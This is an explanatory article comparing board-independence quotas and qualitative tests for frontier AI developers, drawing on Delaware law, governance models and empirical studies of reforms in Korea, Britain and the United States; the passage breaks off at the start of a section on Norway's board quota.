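# Board independence at frontier AI developers: quotas and qualitative tests compared

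## What board independence means and how rules require it

A company's board of directors supervises its managers. An independent director is a board member with no tie to the company or its managers that would compromise their judgement. Stock exchanges, lawmakers and financial regulators have long required companies to have independent directors, reasoning that people who depend on a chief executive will rarely stand up to one. The same concern now applies to frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their boards oversee decisions that could affect many people with no connection to the company.

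Some independence rules rely mainly on a quota, which sets a minimum number or share of board seats for independent directors. Others rely mainly on a judgement about each director's ties. The board may make this judgement itself, or an outside body may have to approve it.

### What a board does and who chooses it

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company or directs the people who do. In practice, it hires the chief executive, sets their pay, reviews performance and approves the largest transactions. Unless the company's documents provide otherwise, each director has one vote, a majority of directors must attend for a meeting to be valid, and a majority of those present decides.

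A board committee is a smaller group of directors that takes on part of the board's work. Delaware law allows a committee to exercise most of the board's powers, but not to change the bylaws or approve a merger that needs a shareholder vote. Listed companies usually have an audit committee for the accounts, a compensation committee for executives' pay and a nominating committee for new directors. Independence rules are often stricter for these committees than for the whole board.

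Shareholders elect the directors, normally from candidates the company nominates. A company may split its board into up to three classes, so that only some seats come up for election each year. Holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove a director at any time and for any reason, but they usually need to show cause if the board has classes. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery restated this rule and struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board.

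### How managers influence directors

Management pressure is any way executives can influence the people who supervise them. It need not involve threats, and some of it is unintentional.

Chief executives can first influence a board when its directors are selected. They usually approve the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always vote it in, according to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014). *Co-opted Boards* uses data on large, mid-sized and small US listed companies from 1996 to 2010, and calls a director "co-opted" if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted. Where the share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and both their pay and capital investment were higher. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were also associated with weak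 monitoring, while those already on the board, who made up about 35% of the average board, were associated with stronger monitoring. The measure of dismissals is rough, since the paper counts any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, and the outcomes concern pay and performance, not safety. Still, the finding is directly relevant to how well directors labelled independent monitor the chief executive.

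A chief executive's influence over the board seems to grow with time. Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, followed US boards from 1918 to 2011 and found that independence rose in the year a company hired a new chief executive, then fell with each further year that person stayed. They interpret this as the result of bargaining, in which chief executives start with little power over the board and gain more the longer they stay.

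Pay gives directors a reason to keep their seats. Spencer Stuart's *Boards Around the World* puts the average US director's package at $336,352, and Delaware lets boards set their own compensation. Most independence tests ignore ordinary director's fees because almost nobody would pass if they counted. Bebchuk, Fried and Walker argue in *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation* that managers also have considerable power over their own pay, which boards are supposed to control.

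Equity, meaning shares or options in the company, differs from fees because a director with a large holding loses money when managers waste the company's money, and so has a reason to watch them. *Setting the Record Straight* (Clarke 2006) cites an Australian study in which chief executives earned less where outside directors held shares. Where those directors held none, the chief executive's pay tended to rise along with their own. Equity may therefore make a director better at protecting shareholders' money, but it also gives the director a financial interest in growth, including growth that puts other people at risk.

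Control of information is probably the hardest kind of influence to remove. Outside directors are part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the managers they supervise. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. This is reasonable, since no director could check everything, but it also reduces the incentive to investigate. KPMG's *UK Corporate Governance Code guidance for boards* (2024) lists several ways board decisions go wrong: managers are not open, they bring matters for sign-off instead of debate, the analysis is inadequate or the notice is too short. Sometimes managers do not have the information either. *Director Independence Reconceived* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by the law professors Claire Hill and Yaron Nili, gives the example of General Motors' faulty ignition switches. Neither the board nor top management learned of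 the problem in a way that showed how serious it was, partly because the company's culture did not reward people who brought bad news.

Friendships are less visible than financial ties. Coles and his co-authors cite earlier research suggesting that chief executives favour candidates who share their views or their social circle. Directors may also befriend managers after years of working together, and it is difficult to write a rule that defines when a friendship is too close.

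Business ties are easier to identify. A director may run a customer or supplier, or be a partner in the company's law firm, and would suffer if managers took the company's business elsewhere. Research funding from the company can have a similar effect on an academic. Directors described as "outside" can still have such ties. Clarke describes a study of Japanese boards that classed anyone with a career outside the firm as an outsider, a definition broad enough to include a lawyer whose main client was the firm.

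Finally, the threat of removal can make directors defer. Executives cannot dismiss a director, but they may be able to keep that person off the next list of candidates. A founder who holds most of the votes can remove a director directly. Directors may also defer in the hope of a reward. Lin (2021), in *Beyond Beholden*, argues that the prospect of future favours influences directors in companies with a controlling shareholder, as do gratitude for past kindness and fear of retaliation. Hill and Nili make a similar point about ordinary companies, where a reputation for deference may help a director win seats on other boards.

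Independence tests catch some influences on directors better than others. Payments and jobs leave records, so a rule can list them. A chief executive's role in choosing a director, or the director's reliance on managers for information, seldom counts as a tie. Rule-makers usually address selection separately, by putting nominations in the hands of a committee of independent directors, who must pass the same tests.

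### The number, the definition and the decision-maker

Anyone who writes an independence rule has to settle how many independent directors the board needs, what "independent" means, and who decides whether a particular person qualifies.

A quota sets how many directors must be independent. The New York Stock Exchange requires a majority at most of the companies it lists (NYSE, 2026). The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) sets the minimum at half the board, excluding the chair, and companies that fall short must explain why. China's securities regulator chose one third in 2001, according to Clarke. A quota can also apply to a single committee, and may require all of its members to be independent.

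A definition of independence can use a bright-line test or a holistic test. A bright-line test lists ties, with amounts and periods, any one of which disqualifies a director. It usually includes a look-back period, the number of past years in which a tie still counts. Companies can apply such a test easily and predictably, but they can also arrange their affairs to stay just below the limits, and the list will omit any tie that its drafters did not foresee. A holistic test requires deciding, from all the facts, whether a director's ties would compromise their judgement. It can take account of an old friendship or an unusually important grant. However, two honest people may reach different answers, and someone who wants a particular answer can justify it more easily than under a bright-line test.

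Elberg, Laukitis and Mayer-Cesiano (2022) stress in *What Exactly Is an Independent Director?* that definitions also vary with their purpose. Clarke distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. An outside director does not work for the company, although some laws define the term more strictly. An independent director has no compromising ties to management in general. A disinterested director has no personal stake in a particular transaction. The last idea is the oldest, and Karmel, in *Is the Independent Director Model Broken?*, traces the modern independent director back to a common-law rule that barred directors from decisions in which they had an interest. For example, a director with no ties to management would still be the wrong person to approve the sale of her own building to the company.

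Rules also differ in who decides whether a director is independent. Under a board determination, the company's own board decides. NYSE and the Financial Reporting Council use this method, and Delaware's statute uses it for some conflicted transactions. The board knows its members well, but it may be subject to the influence the rule is meant to guard against. External certification gives the decision, or the power to approve it, to a regulator, a court or another outside body. A regulator can act before a director joins the board, while a court usually examines the question only after someone has sued. Outside bodies have less reason to please the chief executive, but they also know less and depend on the company to disclose the facts.

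A quota always requires a test, because no one can tell whether a board has "a majority of independent directors" until someone has defined "independent" and applied the definition. A test doesn't require a quota, since a court can examine one director's ties even if no rule sets a number. Regulators therefore have to choose how much to rely on the number of independent directors and how much on the strictness of the test. They could demand a large majority under a loose definition, or a few seats under a strict one that an outsider checks.

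### One board counted three ways

The table below applies a bright-line test to the seven directors of a hypothetical AI developer. The test follows the main features of NYSE's list. It disqualifies anyone the developer employed in the past three years and the head of any customer whose payments exceed a set amount, but it does not disqualify investors or count donations to a tax-exempt body. In this example, the customer pays more than the limit, and the scientist's grant is a donation to her university.

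| Director | Only current employees excluded | Bright-line test | Any tie disqualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | No | No | No |
| President | No | No | No |
| Partner at an investor | Independent | Independent | No |
| Head of a large customer | Independent | No | No |
| Employee who left four years ago | Independent | Independent | No |
| Scientist with a company grant | Independent | Independent | No |
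| Retired judge | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| **Independent directors** | **5 of 7** | **4 of 7** | **1 of 7** |

A majority of seven is four, so the same board meets the quota under the two looser definitions and falls well short under the strictest. Small changes to the bright-line test can also change the result. If the look-back period were five years instead of three, the former employee would no longer qualify, the count would fall to three and the company would have to find another independent director.

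The count also depends on who decides. Under NYSE's rule, at most four directors are independent, because the board must still find that each of those four has no material relationship with the company, meaning a tie strong enough to affect judgement. The UK list of warning signs is longer and would cast doubt on the investor's partner, the customer and the former employee, and perhaps on the scientist. But a UK board may still call any of them independent if it explains why. The count under the UK list could therefore be anywhere from one to five, depending on how convincing the board finds its own explanations.

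Even a majority of independent directors may not control a vote. Suppose four of the board's seven directors are independent under the bright-line test, and two of those four miss a meeting. Delaware's default rules let the remaining five act, so the chief executive, the president and the customer can outvote the two independent directors present. Delaware also allows a company's charter to give some directors more votes than others. A quota based on the number of directors could therefore give independent directors most of the seats but less than half of the voting power.

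### Independent of management, of investors and of the industry

So far, independence has mostly meant independence from management, the traditional American concern. Clarke links this concern to companies with powerful managers and many scattered shareholders. If the aim is to protect those shareholders, there is little reason to exclude a director who owns a lot of stock. Clarke notes that some scholars want outside directors to depend more on shareholders, so that they have someone to answer to.

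Independence from investors requires that a director neither represent a shareholder nor stand to gain much from a rise in the company's value. The partner in the seven-seat example fails this test, even though they may be quite willing to dismiss a poor chief executive. Independence from the industry is broader and requires that a director's income and career not depend on the sector as a whole. A fund manager with stakes in several AI developers, or an executive at a chip supplier, might have no tie to a particular developer and still lose heavily if every developer had to slow down. Tests that examine only ties to the company will usually miss this. The "public director" in US derivatives regulation, who is there to bring an outside view, is one attempt to fill part of the gap.

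All three kinds of independence matter when the risk falls on the public. If a developer's staff find a serious flaw in a new model shortly before its release, managers may still want to go ahead because success would raise their pay and standing. Investors would want the revenue, and suppliers elsewhere in the industry would want the orders. Some of the harm would fall on people with no shares and no vote. A director independent only of management could approve the release in good conscience as the best course for shareholders. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog calls for more attention to this kind of case, in which managers are overzealous on the company's behalf instead of lazy or greedy. It concludes that a lack of ties is a good starting point, but that directors also need the habit of asking what management might have missed.

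A stricter definition raises a problem of accountability. Clarke suggests that a director who serves the public interest should arguably be independent of everyone with an interest in the company, but then asks to whom such a director could be accountable. He also expects that directors who want to keep their jobs and lack security of tenure will tend to answer to whoever appointed them. The retired judge passes every test in the table, but she may still hesitate to object if the chief executive invited her onto the board and can drop her next year. A rule meant to protect the public would have to address who appoints directors and how long they can stay, as well as their ties.

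## What economic theory predicts

A director who owes her seat to the chief executive has a reason to be lenient, yet boards do dismiss chief executives who perform badly. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1996) tries to explain how a board can supervise a chief executive who helped choose its members. It treats independence as the outcome of negotiation between the existing directors and the chief executive over who fills vacancies.

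### Why successful executives get weaker boards

*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes the 1998 version of this model. A company starts with a chief executive whose ability nobody knows for certain. After seeing the first period's results, the board revises its estimate of that ability. It can then hire a replacement, or keep the chief executive and negotiate over salary and the make-up of the board. Next, the board decides whether to pay for a second, closer look at the ability of whoever now runs the company, and it can dismiss that person if the news is bad. Profits in the final period depend on the ability of whoever is left in charge.

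Independence here means a director's willingness to take a second look at the chief executive. Directors with close ties to the chief executive are less willing, perhaps because it would be awkward or would put their own careers at risk. The chief executive enjoys being in charge, and no contract can fully make up for losing that. Because a second look can only increase the risk of dismissal, the chief executive wants directors who are less likely to take one.

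The board gives way on independence more readily than on salary because each extra dollar of salary costs the company a dollar, while a small change in the board's vigilance does little harm. The existing directors think their own level of vigilance is about right, and small moves away from an ideal level matter very little. If moving vigilance a distance *d* from the directors' ideal causes the company a loss of *d*², a move of 0.1 causes a loss of only 0.01. A chief executive whose good results make them hard to replace can win several small concessions of this kind, while one with poor results may lose the job.

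The model assumes that many candidates compete to be the replacement, so a new chief executive has no bargaining power. This fits Graham and his co-authors' finding that independence rises when a new chief executive arrives and then declines. Other evidence is more mixed. Adams and colleagues cite a study by Boone and others that found less independent boards where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares. Baker and Gompers also found less independent boards under more powerful chief executives, but length of service had no clear effect in their data. Celentano (2020) estimated a related model in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* and found that most of the surplus from the bargain went into the chief executive's pay. Board seats may therefore be a smaller part of what powerful executives obtain than the original model suggests.

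A quota would remove from this negotiation the number of seats that go to directors labelled independent, but not the choice of who fills them. A successful chief executive could no longer ask for another insider, but could still ask for an outsider who rarely scrutinizes management.

Adams and colleagues add a caution about imposing a single number. Companies choose their boards in response to their own problems, so a board that looks weak may be the best available choice in a difficult situation. A company that changes its board to match a more profitable rival's could end up worse off. This is a good reason to be careful with simple comparisons between companies, but the argument rests on the assumption that the company bears the consequences of its own choice.

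### Why managers may tell a strict board less

Boards advise and supervise managers, and they need information from managers to do either. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) shows how the two jobs can conflict.

In the model, a company must choose one project from a very large number. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth studying, and with probability *c* nobody else knows. The board can identify the best project in the group only if it knows which group to study, so the chief executive must decide whether to tell it. The board then tries to take control of the decision. If it succeeds, it picks the project best for shareholders. If it fails, it can only give advice, and the chief executive chooses.

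The result depends mainly on three quantities:

- *g* is the gap between the project that is best for shareholders and the one the chief executive prefers.
- *b* is the value the chief executive places on keeping control.
- *I* is the board's independence, from 0 to 1. A higher *I* makes it less costly for directors to challenge the chief executive, so they do it more.

Sharing information gets the chief executive better advice, but it also makes the board more likely to take over. Write *V*₀ for the uncertainty about the best project when the board knows nothing, and *V*₁ for the smaller uncertainty that remains after an informed board has given its advice. The chief executive shares the information only if

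*V*₀ − *V*₁ ≥ *I* × *V*₁ × (*b* − *V*₁).

The left side is the benefit of better advice. On the right, *I* × *V*₁ is the increase in the chance that the board takes over, and *b* − *V*₁ is the chief executive's loss if it does. This loss is slightly less than *b* because an informed board makes a better choice than an uninformed one.

For example, if *g* is 1/12, the paper's formulas give *V*₀ = 1/12 and *V*₁ = 1/36. A chief executive who values control at *b* = 4 shares information with any board whose independence is about 0.5 or less. At *b* = 8 the limit falls to about 0.25, and if *b* is below about 2 the chief executive shares everything even with a fully independent board. The units have no real-world meaning, so a company can't use these numbers to decide how independent its board should be. But they show that the same increase in independence can be harmless or can cut off the board's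 information, depending on how much the chief executive values control.

Shareholders in the model choose the level of independence with this in mind. If the chief executive would share information with any board, they choose a fully independent one. If not, they can appoint a friendlier board so that the chief executive keeps sharing information, or insist on full independence and accept that the board will know less. Adams and Ferreira find that the last option is never the best one when *c* is high enough, because the board then has almost no other source for the information it needs. A frontier AI developer may be close to this case, since few people outside the company can examine an unreleased AI model.

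Adams and Ferreira argue that part-time directors may not be able to get the information by demanding it and punishing a chief executive who withholds it. The directors may not know what to ask for, and cannot easily tell a chief executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

Another way to deal with the problem is to give the board information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. Adams and Ferreira mention the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, as a rule likely to narrow the gap in knowledge. A further option is to separate the jobs of advising and supervising, as countries such as Germany do with a management board and a supervisory board. In the model, the chief executive then speaks freely to the advisers, and the supervisors can be fully independent without any loss of advice. The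 supervisors may still hear very little from the chief executive, so they need sources of their own. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can play a similar role on a single board.

If the model is right, adding outside directors should help least at companies that are hardest to understand from outside. Researchers have since tested this prediction.

### When other people bear the harm

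Both models measure a board's performance by its effect on the company's value. Neither includes non-shareholders whom the company's products could harm, and including them changes several of the conclusions.

Small concessions on vigilance are almost harmless only for people whose ideal level the board has already chosen. People outside the company would probably want more vigilance than shareholders do, and each reduction takes the board further from what they want. If their loss equals the size of the reduction, they lose 0.1 from a cut of 0.1, ten times the company's loss of 0.01. They have no part in the negotiation, so neither side has to consider their loss.

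Hermalin and Weisbach's model also treats profits as evidence of ability. This is reasonable for judging who can run a profitable company, but profits may reveal little about how well someone handles a rare and serious danger. A chief executive who released AI models quickly and without enough testing could produce high profits for years. In the model, those profits would give the executive the power to weaken the board before any harm appeared.

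Some theories give boards a reason to allow mistakes. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and others in which a board may let a chief executive pursue a project that is likely to lose money, because the outcome shows how able that person is. This can be sensible when the company risks its own money, but the argument is much weaker if outsiders bear the harm or the damage is permanent.

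In Adams and Ferreira's model, the board uses what it learns to choose the best project for shareholders. Better information would therefore not help the public unless directors were willing to use it for the public's benefit. Adams and Ferreira also consider boards with other aims, and find that directors whose preferences are closer to the chief executive's give clearer advice but monitor less. By the same reasoning, directors who put public safety first would give less useful advice and intervene more often. People at risk of harm would probably prefer this trade-off, though shareholders might dislike it.

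Even when the harm from a bad decision would fall on outsiders, a chief executive who wants to keep control still has a reason to seek weaker directors and to withhold information from strict ones.

### Precise rules and open standards

The models above take a board's independence as given, but a regulator has to determine which directors are independent, using either a precise rule or a more open standard. Quotas and bright-line tests are rules, while a holistic test is a standard.

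*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because companies have to guess what they require and a court or regulator has to decide each case. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. This favors rules, provided they require the right thing.

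The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how many decisions there will be. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 units to write and 1 unit to apply to each director, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The two cost the same at 100 directors. A stock exchange with hundreds of listed companies would pass that number immediately, so a rule such as a list of forbidden ties makes sense. A regulator responsible for five AI developers with eight directors each would make only 40 decisions in the first round, so the standard would be cheaper. If it reviewed every director every year, however, the rule would become cheaper in the third year. These invented figures leave out the harm from mistakes, which could far outweigh the administrative costs if a weak board approved something dangerous.

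Companies can evade a rule by planning around its limits or finding a tie it does not list, and they can evade a standard by arguing for the answer they want. FindLaw's *Director Independence* cites the Oracle litigation of 2003, in which a Delaware court found that two directors lacked independence even though they clearly met the stock exchange's requirements.

Avci, Schipani and Seyhun observe that rules on board independence concentrate on the number of independent directors and their direct ties to the company because it is hard to assess whether a relationship would impair someone's judgement. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but it leaves out other ties that can also impair judgement. Friendship is the clearest example, although researchers have measured some of its effects.

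A regulator can combine features of rules and standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. With external certification, a regulator could consider all the facts about a candidate, as under a standard, but decide before the person joins the board, so that the company knows in advance whether the candidate counts as independent. This would cost more per director than a checklist.

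### How the number of directors and the quality of the test trade off

No test of independence is perfect, so some directors who pass will not be independent. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates from real boards, shows how far a higher quota can make up for this.

A board of seven needs four truly independent directors for a majority. Let *p* be the chance that a director labelled independent truly is, and assume for now that one director being mislabelled doesn't change the chance that another is. If four directors have the label, all four must be correctly labelled, which has a chance of *p*⁴, or only 0.24 at *p* = 0.7. If six have the label, up to two can be mislabelled, and the chance of a truly independent majority rises to 0.74.

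| Directors labelled independent | *p* = 0.70 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.70, all right or all wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | >0.99 | 0.70 |

A better test can substitute for extra seats. Four labelled directors at *p* = 0.95 give a chance of 0.81, which is higher than six give at *p* = 0.7. To match those six, four would need a *p* of about 0.93.

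The last column shows what happens when the mistakes are perfectly correlated. Suppose one person chose all the directors, and either chose honestly or chose people who would be loyal. Then the labels are all right or all wrong, and the chance of a real majority is 0.7 whether four, five or six directors are labelled independent. With four, this chance is higher than before, because four separate judgements no longer have to be right. But adding a fifth or sixth does not raise it. A better test would still help, as long as the person who chose the directors did not also control the test.

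Real boards probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chief executive controls the whole selection process and none of the directors is truly independent. Otherwise, each labelled director is independent with probability 0.875, so the average probability is still 0.7. The chance that a majority of the board is truly independent is then 0.47 with four labelled directors, 0.70 with five and 0.78 with six. This chance cannot exceed 0.8, however many seats the quota covers.

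Capture can also lower *p*, because *p* depends on who the candidates are as well as on the test. A test might pass every truly independent candidate and wrongly pass 30% of the others. If half the candidates are truly independent, about 77% of those who pass will be too, and a board with six directors who passed has a 0.86 chance of a truly independent majority. If the chief executive fills the list with friends, so that only one candidate in five is truly independent, the same test gives a *p* of about 0.45 and the chance falls to 0.26. Even 0.26 may be too high, since the calculation assumes that independent directors speak up. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Warther in which a director who criticises the chief executive risks losing their seat if most of the board disagrees.

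A regulator can trade off a higher quota of independent directors against a better test of independence only if the chief executive doesn't control who is selected. If the chief executive chooses every director, raising the quota from four to six just gives the chief executive two more of those seats to fill.

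## Studies of rules that imposed a number

Economists have found it hard to show whether outside directors improve a company's results, because companies normally choose their own boards. A rule that makes some companies add outside directors while leaving similar ones alone comes closer to an experiment. Britain, Korea and the United States adopted such rules between 1992 and 2003. Studies of these rules mostly count the directors whom company records class as outside or independent, whether or not that classification is accurate.

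### Why simple comparisons mislead

Most early research compared companies that had many outside directors with companies that had few. *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation* (Dahya and McConnell, 2007) describes a 2002 study by Bhagat and Black of 828 US companies. Poorly performing companies tended to appoint more outside directors, but their results did not improve afterwards. Bhagat and Black also found no significant link between board composition and long-run performance. Agrawal and Knoeber at first found that large US companies with more outside directors had lower market values relative to their assets. The link was no longer significant when they re-examined the same companies and accounted for other differences between them.

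Outside directors may be useful despite these results. Suppose struggling companies earn 5% on their assets and successful ones earn 10%. Only the struggling companies add outside directors, who raise those companies' return to 6%. The companies with more outside directors would then earn four percentage points less than the others, even though those directors had helped.

Comparing companies can also miss an effect. If every company has already chosen the board that suits it best, differences between boards will not appear as differences in profit. Most US boards also already had a majority of outsiders, so researchers had few insider-run companies to compare them with. Following companies over time, as Bhagat and Black did, only partly solves the problem, because a company that changes its board in a slump is probably changing other things too.

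### Korea's 50% rule

The strongest evidence for a quota comes from Korea. After the East Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Korea required listed companies with assets above 2 trillion won, about $2 billion, to give half their board seats to outside directors. These companies also had to have a committee to nominate outside directors and an audit committee with at least two-thirds outside members. Smaller companies had to fill only a quarter of their seats with outsiders. Before the reforms, hardly any Korean company had a board that was half outsiders.

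Black and Kim (2011), in *The effect of board structure on firm value*, compared companies on either side of the size limit. The government announced the reforms in stages between June and August 1999 and at first proposed a limit of 1 trillion won, so the main comparison was between 54 companies with assets of 1 to 4 trillion won and 47 with assets of 0.5 to 1 trillion. Over those months, the larger companies' shares rose by about 15% relative to those of the smaller ones.

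Black and Kim also used Tobin's *q*, here the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by its assets. Between May and December 1999, *q* rose about 14% more at companies above the final limit of 2 trillion won than at mid-sized ones. For a typical large company, this implies a 46% rise in the share price, because debt made up most of the company's value and the whole gain went to the shares. The two estimates, 15% and 46%, cover different periods and somewhat different companies, but they are so far apart that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

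The evidence that something happened to large Korean companies in those months is more convincing. Large companies in six other East Asian economies had no similar gain. In Korea, Black and Kim checked 81 other seven-month periods between 1996 and 2004 and found no jump as large. Profits did not rise at the time either. Some commenters on the paper suggested that investors were welcoming closer government oversight of big companies, not the new boards. But small companies that adopted the same measures voluntarily gained about as much, although they had no reason to expect more oversight.

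The law changed several things at once, so comparing large and mid-sized companies cannot isolate the effect of the quota. Black and Kim tried to separate the effects by following individual companies, including small ones that adopted only some of the measures. Companies whose boards reached 50% outside directors had a *q* about 8% higher, and those that went beyond 50% gained another 6%. An audit committee added about 4%. These figures are less reliable than the main result because many of the companies made the changes voluntarily.

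The study's main weakness is that share prices rose in 1999, but companies did not have to meet the 50% requirement until spring 2001, so it measures what investors expected outside directors to achieve. The gain lasted until at least the end of 2004, so investors did not obviously change their minds after seeing the new boards at work. However, some of the gain may have come at the expense of the insiders who controlled these companies, if outside directors made it harder for them to take money from other shareholders. Black and Kim could not tell how much of the gain was such a transfer. If most of it was, the new boards protected investors without necessarily improving how the companies were run.

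The companies also bargained over the rule, since even a precise quota leaves room to negotiate who has to meet it and when. The trade group for the *chaebol*, Korea's large business groups, opposed the reforms but could not stop them. The chaebol got the size threshold raised from 1 to 2 trillion won and full implementation delayed until 2001.

### Britain's three outside directors

In December 1992, Britain's Cadbury Committee on corporate governance recommended that every listed company have at least three outside directors, rather than a minimum share of the board. Companies could ignore the recommendation, but the London Stock Exchange required those that did to say so and explain why.

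Dahya and McConnell studied 1,124 industrial companies from 1989 to 1996. Of these, 336 had at least three outside directors throughout, 279 always had fewer, and 509 reached three during the period. The average return on assets of these 509 adopters rose from 7.76% in the year before they reached three to 9.71% two years afterwards. The average for other companies in the same industries rose from 9.52% to 9.64%. The adopters gained about 1.8 percentage points more, mostly because their overheads grew more slowly.

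But the adopters started well below their peers and ended up level with them, so some of the improvement may have been an ordinary recovery that would have happened without the new directors. Black and Kim also point out that companies chose whether to comply, and that those with fewer than three outside directors may already have been unusual. Share prices did rise slightly more when a company reached three outside directors than when it added insiders, by an average of 0.44% over two days compared with 0.17%. Dahya and McConnell are careful not to recommend a compulsory minimum, and say the result may be specific to Britain or to the period.

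Companies appear to have reached the number mostly by adding outsiders instead of replacing insiders. Dahya and McConnell cite figures for a random sample of 460 British companies, whose boards grew from an average of 5.7 members before the report to 7.3 after it, while the share of outsiders rose from 35% to 46%. These averages imply that the number of insiders hardly changed, at roughly four. The typical board still had more insiders than outsiders, so the outsiders could question management but not outvote it. A rule that requires a fixed number of independent directors will often have this result unless it also limits board size.

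### Executive pay under the US majority rules

After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, NYSE and Nasdaq required most of their listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many companies already had one, so researchers could compare them with those that had to change. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure*, found that chief executives' pay fell by about 17% at the companies that had to change, relative to the others. Pay fell more at companies with no large outside shareholder on the board, which would make sense if the new directors provided a check that had been missing.

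*CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited* (Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan, 2012) reanalysed the data behind this finding and found that two of the 865 companies accounted for 74% of the estimated fall in CEO pay. One was Apple, where Steve Jobs's pay went from $600 million in 2000 to $1 a year in 2004 and 2005. The other was Fossil, whose chief executive, Kosta Kartsotis, owned about 30% of the company with his brother and asked for his own pay to be cut from $255,000 to almost nothing. As Guthrie and colleagues point out, neither case involved independent directors forcing down excessive pay. Without the two companies, the estimated fall shrinks to around 4%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

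The exchanges also tightened their rules for the committees that set executives' pay. Guthrie and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose at companies that had to make this committee fully independent, especially where large shareholders were well placed to object. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that chief executives had been overpaying themselves with the help of friendly directors. Pay may have risen because chief executives wanted more money in return for closer supervision, but the pay figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

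*Board Independence, CEO Ownership, and Compensation* (2017) studies the same majority rule and finds that chief executives' pay became less closely tied to company performance at the companies the rule affected. Shareholders might see this as a loss, but people worried about a dangerous product might welcome it, since an executive whose pay depends less on the share price has less to gain from rushing a release. None of these studies measured whether executives became more cautious as a result.

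### Outside directors at companies that are hard to understand

If outside directors help some companies and harm others, the average effect can be close to zero even when the individual effects are large. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, report this pattern after the US reforms. When companies added outside directors, performance improved if information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened if it was hard to acquire. This is broadly what one would expect from Adams and Ferreira's model.

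In a 2007 draft, the same economists tested the idea by using professional analysts' earnings forecasts to measure how hard it was to get information about a company. Information was probably easy to get if many analysts followed the company and their forecasts were close together and accurate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. About 36% of the companies did not meet this requirement in 2000, and by 2005 they had increased the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others. The economists used this difference to estimate how additional outside directors affected performance.

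According to the draft, an increase of ten percentage points in outside directors raised the return on assets by 2.9 points where information was easy to obtain and lowered it by 3.9 points where information was hard to obtain. Tobin's *q* rose by 19% in the first case and fell by 31% in the second. These figures are preliminary and hard to take at face value. The average board had ten members, so ten percentage points is one seat, and few individual directors could plausibly change a company's value by a fifth or a third.

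Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, give a more fundamental reason for doubt. The method works only if the companies that had to change were otherwise similar to those that did not. When they compared only similar companies, a company's noncompliance before the law no longer predicted a significant change in its board, so the law could not serve as an experiment. They also found that the two groups had been following different trends before the reforms. Duchin and colleagues posted comments on an early version of this criticism in 2015, and *The Trouble with Instruments* includes those comments in its references. The criticism applies to other studies that use the same US reforms, so the pay results deserve some caution as well.

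The information-cost finding is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with weak causal support. Two other papers suggest how a quota might keep outside directors from getting the information they need. *Death by Committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2016) found that after the US reforms, boards handed more of their work to committees made up entirely of independent directors. It also found evidence that this may have created barriers between independent directors and insiders. Average Tobin's *q* fell by 4.1% after the reforms, but many other things could have lowered it then.

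Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards supervised managers better. They paid less excess compensation, chief executives' jobs depended more on results, and managers manipulated earnings less. But the directors gave weaker advice on strategy. Like the early research, the study compares companies that chose their own arrangements, so the directors' workload may not have caused these differences.

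The US rules also seem to have made boards more alike. According to the 2007 draft, the share of independent directors in 1996 was about 6.9 percentage points higher at companies that outsiders could easily understand than at companies that were hard to understand. By 2005 the gap was 2 points. If companies had good reasons for the difference, a single number removed some useful variation. But the original gap was small, and executives at companies that are hard to understand may have found it easier to keep outsiders off their boards.

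### Norway's quota and the supply of directors

A quota can fail if there are not enough suitable people to fill the seats. Norway's gender quota did not concern independence, but it is relevant because it forced a large and rapid change in who sat on boards. A 2003 law required women to hold at least 40% of board seats at public limited companies, when they held about 9%.

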